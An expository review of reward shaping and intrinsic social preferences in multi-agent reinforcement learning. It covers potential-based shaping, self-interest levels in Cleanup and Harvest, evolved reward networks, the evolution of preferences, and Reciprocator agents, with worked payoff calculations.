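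Agents that keep learning from the game's rewards alone are a harder case, and a change in one agent can spread to the rest. In one Harvest group, for example, a single envious agent fined the other four for pulling ahead, losing a point each time it fired. Without the envy penalty, it would probably learn to stop firing, unless the apples this saved were worth more to it than the points it lost. The other four had no added reward to remove, but sooner or later one would take an extra apple and not be fined. This is a prediction from the rules of the game, not an experimental result.

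A designer can also fade the reward out during training. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose two agents start by valuing each other's payoff as much as their own, and the weight *w* on the other's payoff then falls slowly from 1 to 0. Once *w* drops below 2/3, each agent does better by defecting against a cooperator. Below 1/4, each does better by defecting whatever the other does. A slower fade only delays defection. In other games, cooperation can survive the fade if the designer waits long enough before starting it.

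### Selecting an equilibrium or creating one

Suppose the shaping reward has just been switched off and an agent's partners still cooperate 95% of the time. In the same Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 1 = 4.80 on average and cooperating earns 0.95 × 3 = 2.85. An agent that experiments will find that defecting earns more, and as more agents learn this, cooperation declines.

Suppose a Stag Hunt gives players 4 each for hunting stag together, 0 for hunting stag alone and 3 for hunting hare. With the same partners, hunting stag earns 0.95 × 4 = 3.80 on average and hunting hare earns 3.00. Cooperation lasts because occasional mistakes don't make switching to hare worthwhile.

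Cooperation can last without the added reward in the Stag Hunt, because mutual cooperation was already an equilibrium and the reward only had to lead the agents to it. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only with the added reward, so it needs the reward to last.

Even in the Stag Hunt, whether cooperation lasts depends on when the designer removes the added reward. Under the game's own payoffs, stag is the better choice only if the partner hunts stag more than 3/4 of the time. The added reward lowers this threshold to 3/8 for an agent with *w* = 1. If the designer removes it when partners hunt stag 60% of the time, stag earns an average of 2.4 while hare earns 3, and the agents will drift back to hare.

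Cooperation can be more fragile in larger groups. If all eight players must hunt stag to catch it, and each of a player's seven partners does so 95% of the time, all seven do so in only about 70% of rounds. Hunting stag then earns that player 2.79 on average, less than hunting hare.

Cooperation can also last in the Prisoner's Dilemma if the same players meet repeatedly and punish defection. Suppose each round has a 90% chance of being followed by another, and the partner cooperates until the agent first defects, then defects forever. Always cooperating earns an average total of 30, compared with 14 for defecting from the start. But the agent has this incentive only if its partner has learned to punish defection rather than to cooperate unconditionally, so whether cooperation lasts depends on what the agents learned as well as on the game.

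*Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (2026) seems to show both selection and creation. It studies learning agents that act for human principals. In a scenario with four appliances, agents without an intrinsic bonus tended towards the socially worse equilibrium, while agents with the bonus found the best one more often. This is selection, because the better equilibrium existed without the bonus. The bonus also produced cooperation at values of a game parameter, delta, that were otherwise too low for it. Cooperation at those values would probably stop if the bonus were removed.

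### Prosocial agents in Stag Hunts

The best theoretical support for a temporary reward comes from Peysakhovich and Lerer. They define a generalized Stag Hunt by

h > c ≥ m > g

where h is the payoff for hunting together, c for foraging while the partner hunts, m for foraging when both forage and g for hunting alone. In their model, each player picks the better reply to its belief about how likely its partner is to hunt, then adjusts that belief after seeing what the partner did. If both players start out confident enough to hunt, each round makes them more confident.

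A prosocial reward term makes joint hunting more likely by widening its basin of attraction, the range of starting beliefs that lead to it. Once both players hunt, they keep hunting without the term because each gets a higher payoff from hunting than from switching (h > c).

How stable cooperation is after the shaping reward is removed depends on g, the payoff for hunting alone. In the matrix game, hunting together pays 2 and foraging pays 1. If g is 0, hunting remains the better choice as long as the partner hunts more than half the time. If g is -8, the partner has to hunt more than 90% of the time, so even a few mistakes could end cooperation.

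Their experiments with more players show that a prosocial reward doesn't always lead agents to the good equilibrium. Five agents played the Stag Hunt with their neighbors on a network, each choosing one action for all its games. In a star-shaped network, making only the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group would hunt. When every agent was connected to every other, making one agent prosocial had little effect.

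They also tried a "weak-link" game, where five players each chose an effort level from 0 to 5. Each player's payoff was a multiple of the lowest effort in the group, minus that player's own effort. The players still coordinated poorly on the highest effort, even when all five were prosocial and the multiplier was high.

In two small grid games, much depended on what agents happened to find early in training. In one, picking a young plant gave the picker 1 point, while waiting until it matured gave both players 2. (Peysakhovich and Lerer call this game Harvest, but it isn't the apple game described earlier.) Making just one agent prosocial was enough to help, because agents moving at random often landed on mature plants, so if one agent waited, the other could easily learn to wait too.

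In the other game, a stag chased the nearest agent. That agent was likely to step on the stag before its partner was in position, lose points and learn to stay away, so making only one agent prosocial helped little. When both were prosocial, the partner also had a reason to step in, because this spared the other agent the loss.

Peysakhovich and Lerer scored their agent on the game's own payoff, so the added term did not inflate its measured gains. But they didn't remove the term and continue training, so only theory supports the prediction that hunting would last without it. Removing the term could also have a practical benefit, since a share in others' rewards can slow learning.

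### Rewards that leave the equilibria unchanged

Some added rewards can never create an equilibrium that depends on them. In potential-based shaping, the designer gives every state *s* of the game a number Φ(s), its potential. When the game moves from *s* to the next state *s′*, the agent receives the bonus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the agent's usual discount factor.

Suppose the potential in Cleanup is 10 when the river is clean and 0 when it is dirty, with γ = 0.99. An agent gets a bonus of 9.9 when the river becomes clean, loses 0.1 for each step it stays clean, and loses 10 when it becomes dirty again. After discounting, these add up to zero, however long the river stays clean and whoever cleaned it. If the episode ends before the river becomes dirty again, the total is still zero, because the final state has a potential of zero and the agent loses 10 on reaching it.

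In general, when the bonuses are added up, the potentials of later states cancel and only the starting state's potential is left. Every policy therefore gets the same total bonus, so the bonus can't change which policy is better. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this for a single agent in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, and traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses that didn't cancel in this way.

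Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the result to several agents. The bonus doesn't change an agent's best response to the other agents' fixed policies, so the game's equilibria stay the same.

Potential-based shaping can still change which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko prove that an agent with the bonus learns exactly as if it had started with its estimate of each state's value raised by Φ(s). These starting estimates affect what the agent tries early on, and therefore what its partners experience. A well-chosen potential might steer learners towards joint hunting in a Stag Hunt with several states. It can't favour cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, because both actions start from the same state and end the game, so both get the same bonus.

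Social preferences generally lack this property. A prosocial agent's bonus depends on what its partner earned, and no later deduction cancels it. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, setting *w* = 1 moves the equilibrium from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. Guilt and envy penalties also accumulate without being cancelled, and an influence bonus depends on actions as well as states.

Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved that the potential-based form is necessary as well as sufficient for preserving equilibria in every game. Any state-based bonus without that form changes the equilibria of at least one game, though not necessarily all games. In the Stag Hunt above, both players hunting stag and both hunting hare remain equilibria at *w* = 1, and the prosocial term changes only how easily learners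 reach each one. A social preference is therefore sometimes safe to remove, but the designer has to check the game, whereas potential-based shaping is guaranteed to leave the equilibria unchanged.

The guarantee may not hold if the designer fades the bonus. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) points out that earlier proofs assumed the potential of a state never changes. The bonuses within each episode still cancel if the designer lowers the potential only between episodes, but if the potential changes during an episode, the agent may later lose more or less than it gained.

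The delayed-penalty experiment did not settle whether inequity aversion works as an early warning or by making defection unprofitable. Potential-based shaping could also help answer this. In Harvest, a potential based on the number of apples left would give an early warning without changing the incentives. If agents learned restraint with this shaping and kept it after the shaping ended, slow learning was probably the main obstacle.

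### How much reward must agents share?

Willis and colleagues approach the problem from the other direction and calculate how much sharing a game needs. Each of n players keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so player i ends up with

r′ᵢ = s · rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) · Σ rⱼ

where the sum runs over the other players. The self-interest level s\* is the largest share players can keep while cooperation is still the better choice whatever the others do. At s = 1/n every player receives an equal part of the total, so s\* can't be lower than that.

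In their three-player version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector gains 1 for itself, while a cooperator gives 3 to the other two players, split equally. A player that keeps a share s of its own reward gains s by defecting. If it cooperates, it gets back (1 − s)/2 of the 3 it gave away. The two payoffs are equal when s = 3/5, compared with 3/4 in the two-player game. For n players, with the gift of 3 still split equally among the others, the break-even share is s\* = 3/(n + 2), which falls to 1/3 for seven players.

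Targeted sharing can do better. In another version, each player's cooperation benefits only the next player in a circle. Players can keep 3/4 of their rewards if each one sends the remaining quarter to the previous player, whose cooperation benefits them.

This standard is stricter than requiring mutual cooperation to be an equilibrium. Willis and colleagues find s\* = 2/3 for their Stag Hunt, although mutual cooperation in that game is stable without any sharing. Players need the extra sharing to leave mutual defection, so a group that is already cooperating may need less sharing than s\* implies.

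Nobody can work out s\* by hand for grid games, so Willis, Du and colleagues estimated it by training agents in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025). They began with one agent, added others until the group was complete, and had each learn from its own reward. They then gradually lowered the share of reward that each agent kept, and looked for the point where the group's total return was no longer statistically worse than the best they had measured. They used PPO and five random seeds, with 18 million training steps at each stage.

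| Share each agent keeps | Commons Harvest, total return | Clean Up, total return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 | – |
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |

They estimate s\* at between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up, both with seven agents. At a share of 0.25, a co-player's apple is worth half as much to an agent as its own. Agents in Guo and colleagues' Clean Up experiments did best at that same weight.

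The early stages of training provide evidence about what happens when an added reward is removed, because the agents were then learning from the game's own reward. In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four agents kept the apples growing in all five runs, but the group's return collapsed with five to seven agents. As a group grows, each harvester bears a smaller share of the loss from its own overpicking. Cooperation in a group of three or four might therefore survive the removal of an added reward, even if it would fail in a group of seven.

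Willis and colleagues also put together seven policies that had learned to harvest or clean while training alone. Without reward exchange, they didn't settle into cooperation, so knowing how to keep a patch alive was evidently not enough to maintain restraint. This is fairly close to a removal test, except that the agents had never cooperated with each other.

Researchers froze policies trained with and without exchange and mixed them in different proportions to test whether an agent would gain by defecting. In Commons Harvest, the selfish policy always earned more, however many of the others cooperated. This suggests that the exchange was sustaining the cooperation, not just helping agents find it, and that removing the exchange would undo it. In Guo and colleagues' versions of Harvest, however, cooperating earned more if everyone else cooperated. The two groups trained different policies,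 and each compared only two of the many possible ways to play, so it's still unclear whether an agent in Harvest earns more by defecting when everyone else cooperates.

In Clean Up, removing the reward exchange would probably cause a partial loss of cooperation. In a recording of one run before the exchange, three agents cleaned the river until apples appeared, left to eat, and came back only when the apples ran out. After the exchange, one of the three cleaned full-time and ate nothing, and its only reward was its share of what the others picked. Without that share it would earn nothing, so it would have a strong incentive to leave the river, but the group could go back to cleaning occasionally.

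Earlier results for five agents also suggest some loss of cooperation. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021) describes how Hughes and colleagues trained cooperators with a small group reward and defectors that couldn't clean. In a group with four cooperators, the fifth agent earned more if it was a defector than if it was a cooperator.

Externality Mushrooms, the third game that Willis and colleagues tested, was not a social dilemma by their definition. Red mushrooms give 1 point to the agent that eats them, and green ones give 2 points split among everyone. Since eating a mushroom makes more of the same color grow, eating green ones gives even a selfish agent more points, but only after a long delay. Selfish agents that started in the full group of five did not learn this and ate almost only red ones. Agents that started alone,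 where a green mushroom was worth the full 2 points, learned to eat more green ones and kept doing so as others joined. They needed only temporary help to learn a good policy, with no permanent change to their rewards.

Reaching cooperation may take more sharing than maintaining it. When Willis and colleagues started from the policies trained alone instead of from a selfish group, agents also learned to cooperate while keeping slightly more than s\*, though more slowly. Willis and colleagues only lowered the share that agents keep, so the obvious next experiment is to start with a cooperative group and raise that share until cooperation breaks down.

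### Training with random social preferences

Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, evaluated agents without their added reward. During training, agents share rewards according to weights that set who shares with whom and how much, and these weights change each episode. Each agent sees the weights with random noise and knows how noisy its own information is. The amount of noise differs between agents. An agent often can't tell whether its partner gains from its success, so it has to judge by what the partner does.

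For evaluation, Baker removed both the sharing and the noise. The agents played the original game, and their inputs indicated this. Their policies were frozen, so they didn't learn from these games.

The main test was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 2, 0 and −2. During training, each round had a 10% chance of being the last, and evaluation games lasted exactly ten rounds. Ordinary selfish agents learned to defect. Agents trained with random preferences cooperated with copies of themselves and defected more against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated. This conditional cooperation persisted without the added reward and with unshaped partners.

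When agents in a group shared rewards in fixed, almost equal proportions and knew it, reciprocity never emerged. When both agents saw the same noise, they ended up defecting. When they saw different noise at the same level, they cooperated, but often kept cooperating with a partner that always defected. It also helped to replace 10% of agents during training with earlier versions of themselves, which gave the others more varied partners.

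The success fits the idea that shaping selects among equilibria of the original game. Against a partner that permanently punishes defection, always cooperating in this game earns an average of 20, while defecting from the start earns 4. The original game therefore already rewarded cooperation between agents that punish defection, but selfish learners didn't find that equilibrium.

Baker's agents had also experienced the original incentives during training. He drew the groupings at random, including groups of one, so with two agents about half of the training episodes would have had no reward sharing, though the agents couldn't be sure when this was the case. Switching off the sharing was therefore a gentler test than removing a reward that agents have always had.

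Baker mentions that, in most of his games, agents did better at evaluation when their inputs indicated that they were uncertain, even though there was no sharing and no actual noise. Some of their cooperation may therefore have depended on an input that a designer could switch off.

Results were weaker in more complicated settings. In a three-player version, agents could learn about a partner by watching it play someone else. In the hardest test, they cooperated with a cooperative partner up to 60% more than with a defector, but only in some runs. In Oasis, a survival game with enough food for two of the three agents, one agent accounted for up to 90% of deaths, which suggests that the other two had formed an alliance against it. The average reward was higher than for selfish agents, but much of that gain depended on excluding the third agent.

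In Cleanup and Harvest, the method reached collective returns similar to those of earlier designs, and uncertainty about the preferences made no important difference. Baker reports only collective returns for these two games, so it's unclear whether the agents had learned to withhold cooperation from free riders.

Even the reciprocal agents might stop reciprocating if they kept learning from the game's own reward. In a group where everyone cooperates, an agent that has forgotten how to punish gets as much reward as one that remembers. Once enough agents have forgotten, defecting again brings more reward than cooperating.

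## Do shaped agents come out ahead when only the game's own reward counts?

Shaped agents usually earn less from the game than selfish partners who can't recognize them, though they may still earn more than they would in an entirely selfish group. They can come out ahead if they mostly meet agents like themselves, or if their partners can tell how they will respond. Support for this comes mainly from economic theory, along with one experiment in which selection rather than a designer chose the agents' intrinsic rewards.

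### Three scores for one agent

In a five-player version of Fehr and Schmidt's public-goods game, each player has 1 unit to keep or contribute, and each unit contributed gives every player 0.4.

An agent's training return includes its intrinsic reward. Its extrinsic return counts only the reward it receives from the game, and the group's extrinsic return is the total for all agents. Du and colleagues divide that total by the number of agents and call the result social welfare. The table shows all three returns for an agent with a guilt weight of 0.9 and no envy.

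| What happens | Agent's training return | Agent's own extrinsic return | Group's extrinsic return |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five contribute | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10 |
| The agent and three others contribute, one free rides | 1.6 | 1.6 | 9 |
| The agent stops as well, leaving three contributors | 1.53 | 2.2 | 8 |
| The agent free rides on four contributors | 1.7 | 2.6 | 9 |
| Nobody contributes | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5 |

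When one player is already free riding, the agent would raise its own extrinsic return from 1.6 to 2.2 if it also stopped contributing. But that would lower both its training return and the group's total, so the agent learns to keep contributing, and a researcher who looked only at those two scores would see no problem. The group's total also doesn't show who is free riding, since it is 9 whether the agent is one of the four contributors and earns 1.6 or is the free rider and earns 2.6.

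A contributor earning 1.6 comes out ahead of the 1.0 it would get if nobody contributed, but behind the free rider's 2.6 and the 2.2 it could get if it stopped contributing.

In 2018, an anonymous reviewer of the inequity-aversion paper by Hughes and colleagues recommended accepting it but asked what inequity-averse agents were for. If a designer controls every agent, as in robot soccer, the reviewer didn't see why the designer wouldn't just optimize the joint reward. If the designer controls only some of them, the reviewer asked whether guilt was a bad idea, since it makes an agent "very exploitable". If the aim was to study how such preferences might evolve, the reviewer wanted to see what each type of agent earned in mixed populations, because that would decide which type spread.

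Each of these purposes calls for a different comparison. A designer who controls all five players can look at the group's total. A designer who controls one should compare 1.6 with 2.2, and someone studying evolution should compare 1.6 with 2.6. The published paper reports only group measures, so readers can't make the last two comparisons from it.

### Letting selection choose the reward

*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (2019) is the closest to the evolutionary study the reviewer had in mind. Wang, Hughes and colleagues put groups of five agents in Cleanup and Harvest and let the intrinsic reward evolve according to what agents earned from the game.

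A small neural network, the reward network, calculated each agent's intrinsic reward:

u = v₁ · max(0, W₁ · f + b₁) + v₂ · max(0, W₂ · f + b₂)

f is a list of five numbers, one for each agent in the group, with the agent's own number first. In the main version, these are the same kind of fading totals that inequity-averse agents compare, but they halve about every 27 steps. W₁ and W₂ each contain five weights, and the whole reward function has 14 adjustable numbers. Depending on their values, an agent may find it rewarding or unpleasant when others earn apples, or be indifferent.

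During its lifetime, each agent learned from the sum of its extrinsic and intrinsic rewards. Over a much longer period, altered copies of fitter agents replaced those with low fitness, and fitness was based only on apples minus fines. An intrinsic reward could therefore spread only if it led to behavior that earned more from the game.

Wang and colleagues varied how they assigned reward networks and how they grouped agents. With individual networks, each of the 50 agents in the population had its own network, and the agent's own return determined whether that network spread. With shared networks, the reward networks formed a separate population, and all five players in an episode received the same one. The group's total return determined that network's fitness, while each policy still competed on its own player's return.

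Random matching chose the five players by chance. Assortative matching ranked the agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped those of similar rank. In Cleanup, the ranking used the number of steps an agent had spent cleaning in its last episode. In Harvest, agents ranked as more cooperative the further their return had fallen below the group's average, so an agent that was bad at finding apples would also have counted as cooperative.

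| Reward network | Matching | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | 0 | 400 |
| None | Assortative | No better | No better |
| Individual | Random | No better | Moderately better |
| Individual | Assortative | Very high | Very high |
| Shared | Random | Very high | Very high |

A group scores 400 in Harvest if everyone picks as fast as possible. Wang and colleagues report that shared networks did as well as Hughes and colleagues' hand-designed inequity aversion, which had scored 275 in Cleanup and 750 in Harvest.

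The public-goods game helps explain why individual networks needed assortative matching. A contributor gives up 1 and gets back 0.4 from its own contribution. With random matching, contributors therefore earn 0.6 less than free riders on average, however common they are. Now suppose that each co-player is sure to be of the player's own type with probability σ, and is otherwise a random draw from a population in which a share *x* contribute. The average returns are then

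- contributor: 0.4 + 1.6 · (σ + (1 − σ)*x*)
- free rider: 1 + 1.6 · (1 − σ)*x*

Contributors earn more once σ is above 0.375. They still earn less than any free rider in their own group, but they are in better groups often enough to make up for it.

Assortative matching made no difference without a reward network, probably because selfish agents that had cleaned a lot in one episode still learned to free ride in later ones. Matching let agents earn more of the game's reward if they kept cooperating, but they also needed an intrinsic reward that stopped them from learning to defect.

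Shared networks avoid the problem by giving all five players the same intrinsic reward, so a network can't do well by making its player exploit others in the group who have a more generous reward. Selection compares groups instead. In the public-goods game, a reward that made everyone contribute would score 10, compared with 5 for one that made everyone free ride.

The success of shared networks doesn't show how agents with the evolved reward would do with unshaped partners, because the two kinds of agent never played together. Individual networks with random matching are the better test, and selection produced no cooperation with them in Cleanup. Wang and colleagues say that such networks tend to evolve selfishly, as evolutionary theory predicts. But they don't report separate earnings for more and less altruistic agents, so selection may also have had trouble finding a useful reward among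 so many combinations of weights.

The evolved rewards differed between the two games. In Cleanup, one of the two v weights ended up near zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that it was enough for agents to find others' earnings rewarding, which is closer to altruism than to guilt. In Harvest, both weights were large and had opposite signs, which the researchers suggest may have helped agents respond to overpicking.

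Even the successful groups in Cleanup had less equal returns than those in Harvest, so a high group return didn't guarantee a high return for each member. The inequality fits a division of labor in which some agents clean while others eat. Harvest agents with individual networks fined each other more than those with the shared network, which reduced their returns.

In another version, f contained each agent's estimate of its future earnings instead of its recent ones. With shared networks, this version still did better than having no intrinsic reward, but it was less stable than the main version and usually did worse, probably because agents had to learn to predict their earnings before the intrinsic reward became useful. Both versions assumed that every agent knew the others' rewards or estimates exactly.

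### When can an unselfish preference survive?

Economists had been studying the same problem since 1992, when Güth and Yaari introduced what is now called the indirect evolutionary approach. In its models, players act on their preferences, but their material payoffs determine which preferences become more common. Preferences correspond to an agent's full training reward, and material payoffs to its extrinsic return. A preference is evolutionarily stable if, once almost everyone has it, the few players with a different one earn less.

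The answer depends largely on whether players can see each other's preferences. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2023) summarizes what Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) found for random matching. Only efficient outcomes can survive if preferences are fully visible, while selfish behavior survives if they are completely hidden.

Suppose some players in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 have a guilt weight of 0.6 and the rest are selfish. If players can see each other's preferences, two guilty players can cooperate and earn 3 each. When a guilty player meets a selfish one, both defect and earn 1. Selfish players never earn more than 1, so guilty players do better on average.

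If preferences are hidden, a guilty player has to treat everyone alike. It is willing to cooperate as long as more than half the population is guilty and cooperating. With a guilty share of *x*, it earns 3*x* on average, while a selfish player earns 1 + 4*x*, so the guilty share shrinks to one half. Below that, guilty players defect too. They may remain, since they earn as much as everyone else, but their guilt no longer affects what they do.

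Visibility doesn't help a player with *w* = 1, because it would cooperate even with a partner it knew to be selfish. A player can benefit from visibility in this game only if it treats different partners differently.

In practice, players' preferences are neither fully visible nor fully hidden. Dekel and colleagues had found that a signal that fully revealed the other player's preferences could undermine a strict equilibrium (one where a player who deviates alone does worse), even if players rarely received it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a few newcomers could defect by default and cooperate only when they were certain they had met one another. They would earn 3 instead of 1 in those encounters and lose nothing in others. Pardo (2017) proves in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* that this doesn't work if the signal is almost uninformative, however often players receive it. A newcomer who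 trusted such a signal would mostly cooperate with defectors.

Players might also fake the signal. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) points out that results based on visible preferences are vulnerable to mimics, which appear to prefer cooperation but defect on cooperators. Its model therefore lets preferences evolve together with the abilities to detect them and to deceive. A shaped agent that cooperates with anyone who has recently cleaned the river, for example, could likewise lose out to one that cleans just enough to gain its cooperation.

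*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) applies this approach to AI systems. In its basic model, people are matched at random and their preferences are hidden, so those preferences can't change how others respond. A moral AI system has commitment value because others can see that it is committed to a course of action, which can change how they respond.

### How much does sorting help?

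In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2012) keep preferences hidden but let players meet their own type more often than by chance. Partners might share preferences because they inherited them from the same ancestor or learned them in the same culture. The index of assortativity, σ, is 0 when matching is random and 1 when each type meets only itself.

They consider players whose utility is

(1 − κ) · π(x, y) + κ · π(x, x)

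where π is the material payoff, x is the player's own strategy and y is its partner's. The second term is what the player would earn if its partner did the same as it does. At κ = 0 the player is selfish, and at κ = 1 it always chooses what would be best if both players chose it. Under some technical conditions, Alger and Weibull prove that κ = σ is stable. If the usual player is less moral than this, a few newcomers who cooperate more can profit because they meet each other often enough. If it is more moral, newcomers who cooperate less can profit.

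With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, their formula gives the following result:

- If κ is 1/4 or less, the player always defects.
- Between 1/4 and 2/3, it cooperates with probability (4κ − 1)/(1 + κ).
- If κ is 2/3 or more, it always cooperates.

When σ is 0.5, for example, the stable player cooperates two-thirds of the time. Full cooperation requires σ to be at least 2/3, so a slight tendency to meet one's own type isn't enough. The same limits apply to *w*, the weight on a partner's payoff, in the original calculation for this game.

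By contrast, when a player's payoff doesn't depend on what its partner does, selfishness remains stable at any σ. There is no dilemma in that case, and a moral player would do the same as a selfish one.

Researchers who give every agent in a training group the same intrinsic reward in effect set σ to 1, the value most favorable to cooperation. If they then place one of these agents among selfish strangers, σ is close to 0. On this theory, even an agent that learned perfectly in training can score high in self-play and then earn less than its new partners.

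But the theory doesn't apply directly to Cleanup or Harvest. Alger and Weibull study pairs of players who know how common each type is but can't tell which type they have met. In these games, agents can watch each other over an episode of 1,000 steps, which may reveal something about the others' preferences. Whether they use this information depends on what they learned to notice in training.

### When players choose their partners

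Wang and Wu let players leave a partner for another pairing that both its members prefer. A player that cares only about the pair's total payoff (*w* = 1) will accept a very unequal split, even though its generosity may make it a popular partner. Selfish players protect their own share but can get stuck in an outcome with a low total.

For every fixed weighting *w*, from 0 to 1, of a player's own payoff and the pair's total, Wang and Wu find a game in which that player is at a disadvantage. So no single amount of altruism is best for an agent that might face any game, though a designer who knows the game may still be able to choose a good weight.

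Wang and Wu identify two kinds of preference that can do better. One puts the pair's total payoff first and uses the player's own payoff to choose among efficient outcomes. When preferences are visible, these players can leave an unfair partner, find each other and share the highest total equally. When preferences are hidden, they may not risk leaving, because a new partner might not have the preferences it appears to have.

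The other kind, which Wang and Wu call parochial, values only interactions with players of its own type, and in those interactions it tries to maximize the pair's total. It still does well when types are hidden, because a parochial player gets nothing it values from staying with a different type and so has nothing to lose by trying to leave.

In standard versions of Cleanup and Harvest, agents can't leave their group. A cleaner grouped with free riders can stop cleaning but can't join another group, so it lacks the protection that partner choice gives in this model.

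### When is an added reward worth having?

None of this means that designers should always train agents on the game's own reward. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separate the reward an agent learns from and the score its designer cares about. They define the optimal reward function as

r\* = arg max E[F(h)]

where h is everything that happens to an agent that learns from reward function r, F is the designer's score for that history, and the average is over the environments the agent might face. The designer searches a set of reward functions that includes one based directly on F. The best reward in the set can therefore never do worse than that one, and it may do better.

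In one of Singh, Lewis and Barto's experiments, a single agent lived on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. F increased by one for every step the agent wasn't hungry. Drinking didn't add to F, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each over a lifetime of 75,000 steps. Every reward function that beat the best hunger-only one penalized the agent for being thirsty while hungry.

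Scores peaked with an extra penalty of 0.04 for each thirsty step, and only a narrow range around that value gave an advantage. Some rewards made the agent thirsty much less often, but they made avoiding thirst so valuable that it ate less. Judging those agents by how well they avoided thirst would be misleading, as would judging a shaped agent by its training return, which includes the shaping reward.

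A later experiment shows how an added reward can prepare an agent for something that hasn't happened yet. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues put an agent in a grid with two boxes that contained no food for the first 10,000 of its 20,000 steps. Of 54,000 reward functions, the best one made opening a box relatively rewarding. The agent spent the first half of its life learning to reach and open the boxes, so it could start eating as soon as food appeared.

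An intrinsic reward in a social dilemma might help in the same way. Wang and colleagues argue that evolved rewards turn a group's long-term success into a signal that agents can learn from immediately. But with several agents, one agent's reward can also change what the others do, so the best reward depends on the other agents.

Suppose two designers each build an agent for the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each cares only about its own agent's extrinsic return and chooses between *w* = 1 and no added reward. If both choose *w* = 1, their agents get 3 each. If only one does, its agent gets 0 and the other gets 5. If neither does, the agents get 1 each. The designers face the same Prisoner's Dilemma as their agents, and each does better by leaving the reward out, whatever the other does.

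If the agents learn together, a designer choosing between a guilt weight of 0.6 and no added reward loses nothing by adding guilt and might gain from it, because a guilty agent learns to defect against a selfish one. Adding guilt is no longer safe if the designer stops the agent's learning while it is cooperating, since a defector can then exploit it.

A designer who cared about the pair's total instead would choose *w* = 1 even for an agent facing a defector, because the total would rise from 2 to 5.

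## Can an intrinsic reward be designed to withstand selfish partners?

An intrinsic reward can withstand selfish partners if it makes an agent's cooperation depend on what those partners do. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents rewarded for responding to help with help and to harm with harm got selfish learners to cooperate and lost little to opponents built to exploit them. Rewards tied to reputation have also produced high levels of cooperation, but mostly in groups where every learner had the reward.

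### Returning help and harm

A guilty or altruistic agent can limit the harm it does, but its reward gives it no reason to change what a selfish partner gains from defecting. The envious agent in Harvest changed that gain by fining others, but it fined whoever was ahead, whether or not they had done harm. In *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) designed agents called Reciprocators, whose reward depends on how a partner has affected their returns.

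The algorithm first estimates how much one agent's action changed the other's expected return. It compares the return expected after that action with the average over all the actions the agent might have taken, weighted by how likely each one was. Call this difference V. The Reciprocator then keeps a running balance with its partner:

B(t) = B(t − 1) + V(partner → self) − V(self → partner)

Its intrinsic reward at each step is

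r(t) = B(t − 1) · V(self → partner)

The reward is positive when the Reciprocator helps a partner with a positive balance or harms one with a negative balance.

An example is a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, in which only immediate payoffs count and each player has been cooperating half the time. If the partner defects while the Reciprocator cooperates, the Reciprocator gets 0 instead of an average of 1.5, and its cooperation gives the partner 5 instead of an average of 3. The balance falls to −1.5 − 2 = −3.5. If the partner defects again, the Reciprocator gets an intrinsic reward of 7 for defecting and −7 for cooperating. If the partner instead cooperates while the Reciprocator defects, the balance returns to zero. This resembles tit for tat, the strategy of copying a partner's last move.

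Zhou and colleagues paired Reciprocators with ordinary selfish learners, with LOLA, and with two other types of agent that account for their opponent's learning, M-MAML and Model-Free Opponent Shaping (MFOS). M-MAML learns a starting policy that does well as both players keep learning. MFOS learns over many complete training runs against an opponent that starts afresh each time. Each cell in the table gives the score of the agent named at the top, then its opponent's. Constant mutual cooperation would score −1 and constant mutual defection −2.

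| Opponent | Reciprocator | Selfish learner |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish learner | −1.03 / −1.06 | −1.98 / −1.98 |
| LOLA | −1.05 / −1.08 | −1.52 / −1.30 |
| M-MAML | −1.05 / −1.13 | −1.28 / −1.25 |
| MFOS | −1.06 / −0.98 | −1.88 / −0.65 |

Two selfish learners ended up defecting almost all the time. Giving one of them the reciprocal reward brought both close to full cooperation, and the agent with the reward scored slightly higher than its partner. These scores count only extrinsic reward and are reported for each player, so they show how each agent fared, which group totals do not.

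Zhou and colleagues also claim that Reciprocators resist exploitation by the more sophisticated agents, which is nearly true in this game. MFOS beat a selfish learner by 1.23 points and a Reciprocator by only 0.08. With the usual payoffs for this version, a lone defector gets 0 and its partner −3, so a gap of 0.08 means that MFOS defected on a cooperating Reciprocator in about 3% of rounds, after subtracting the rounds where the reverse happened. LOLA resisted MFOS slightly better, tying with it at −1.02 each.

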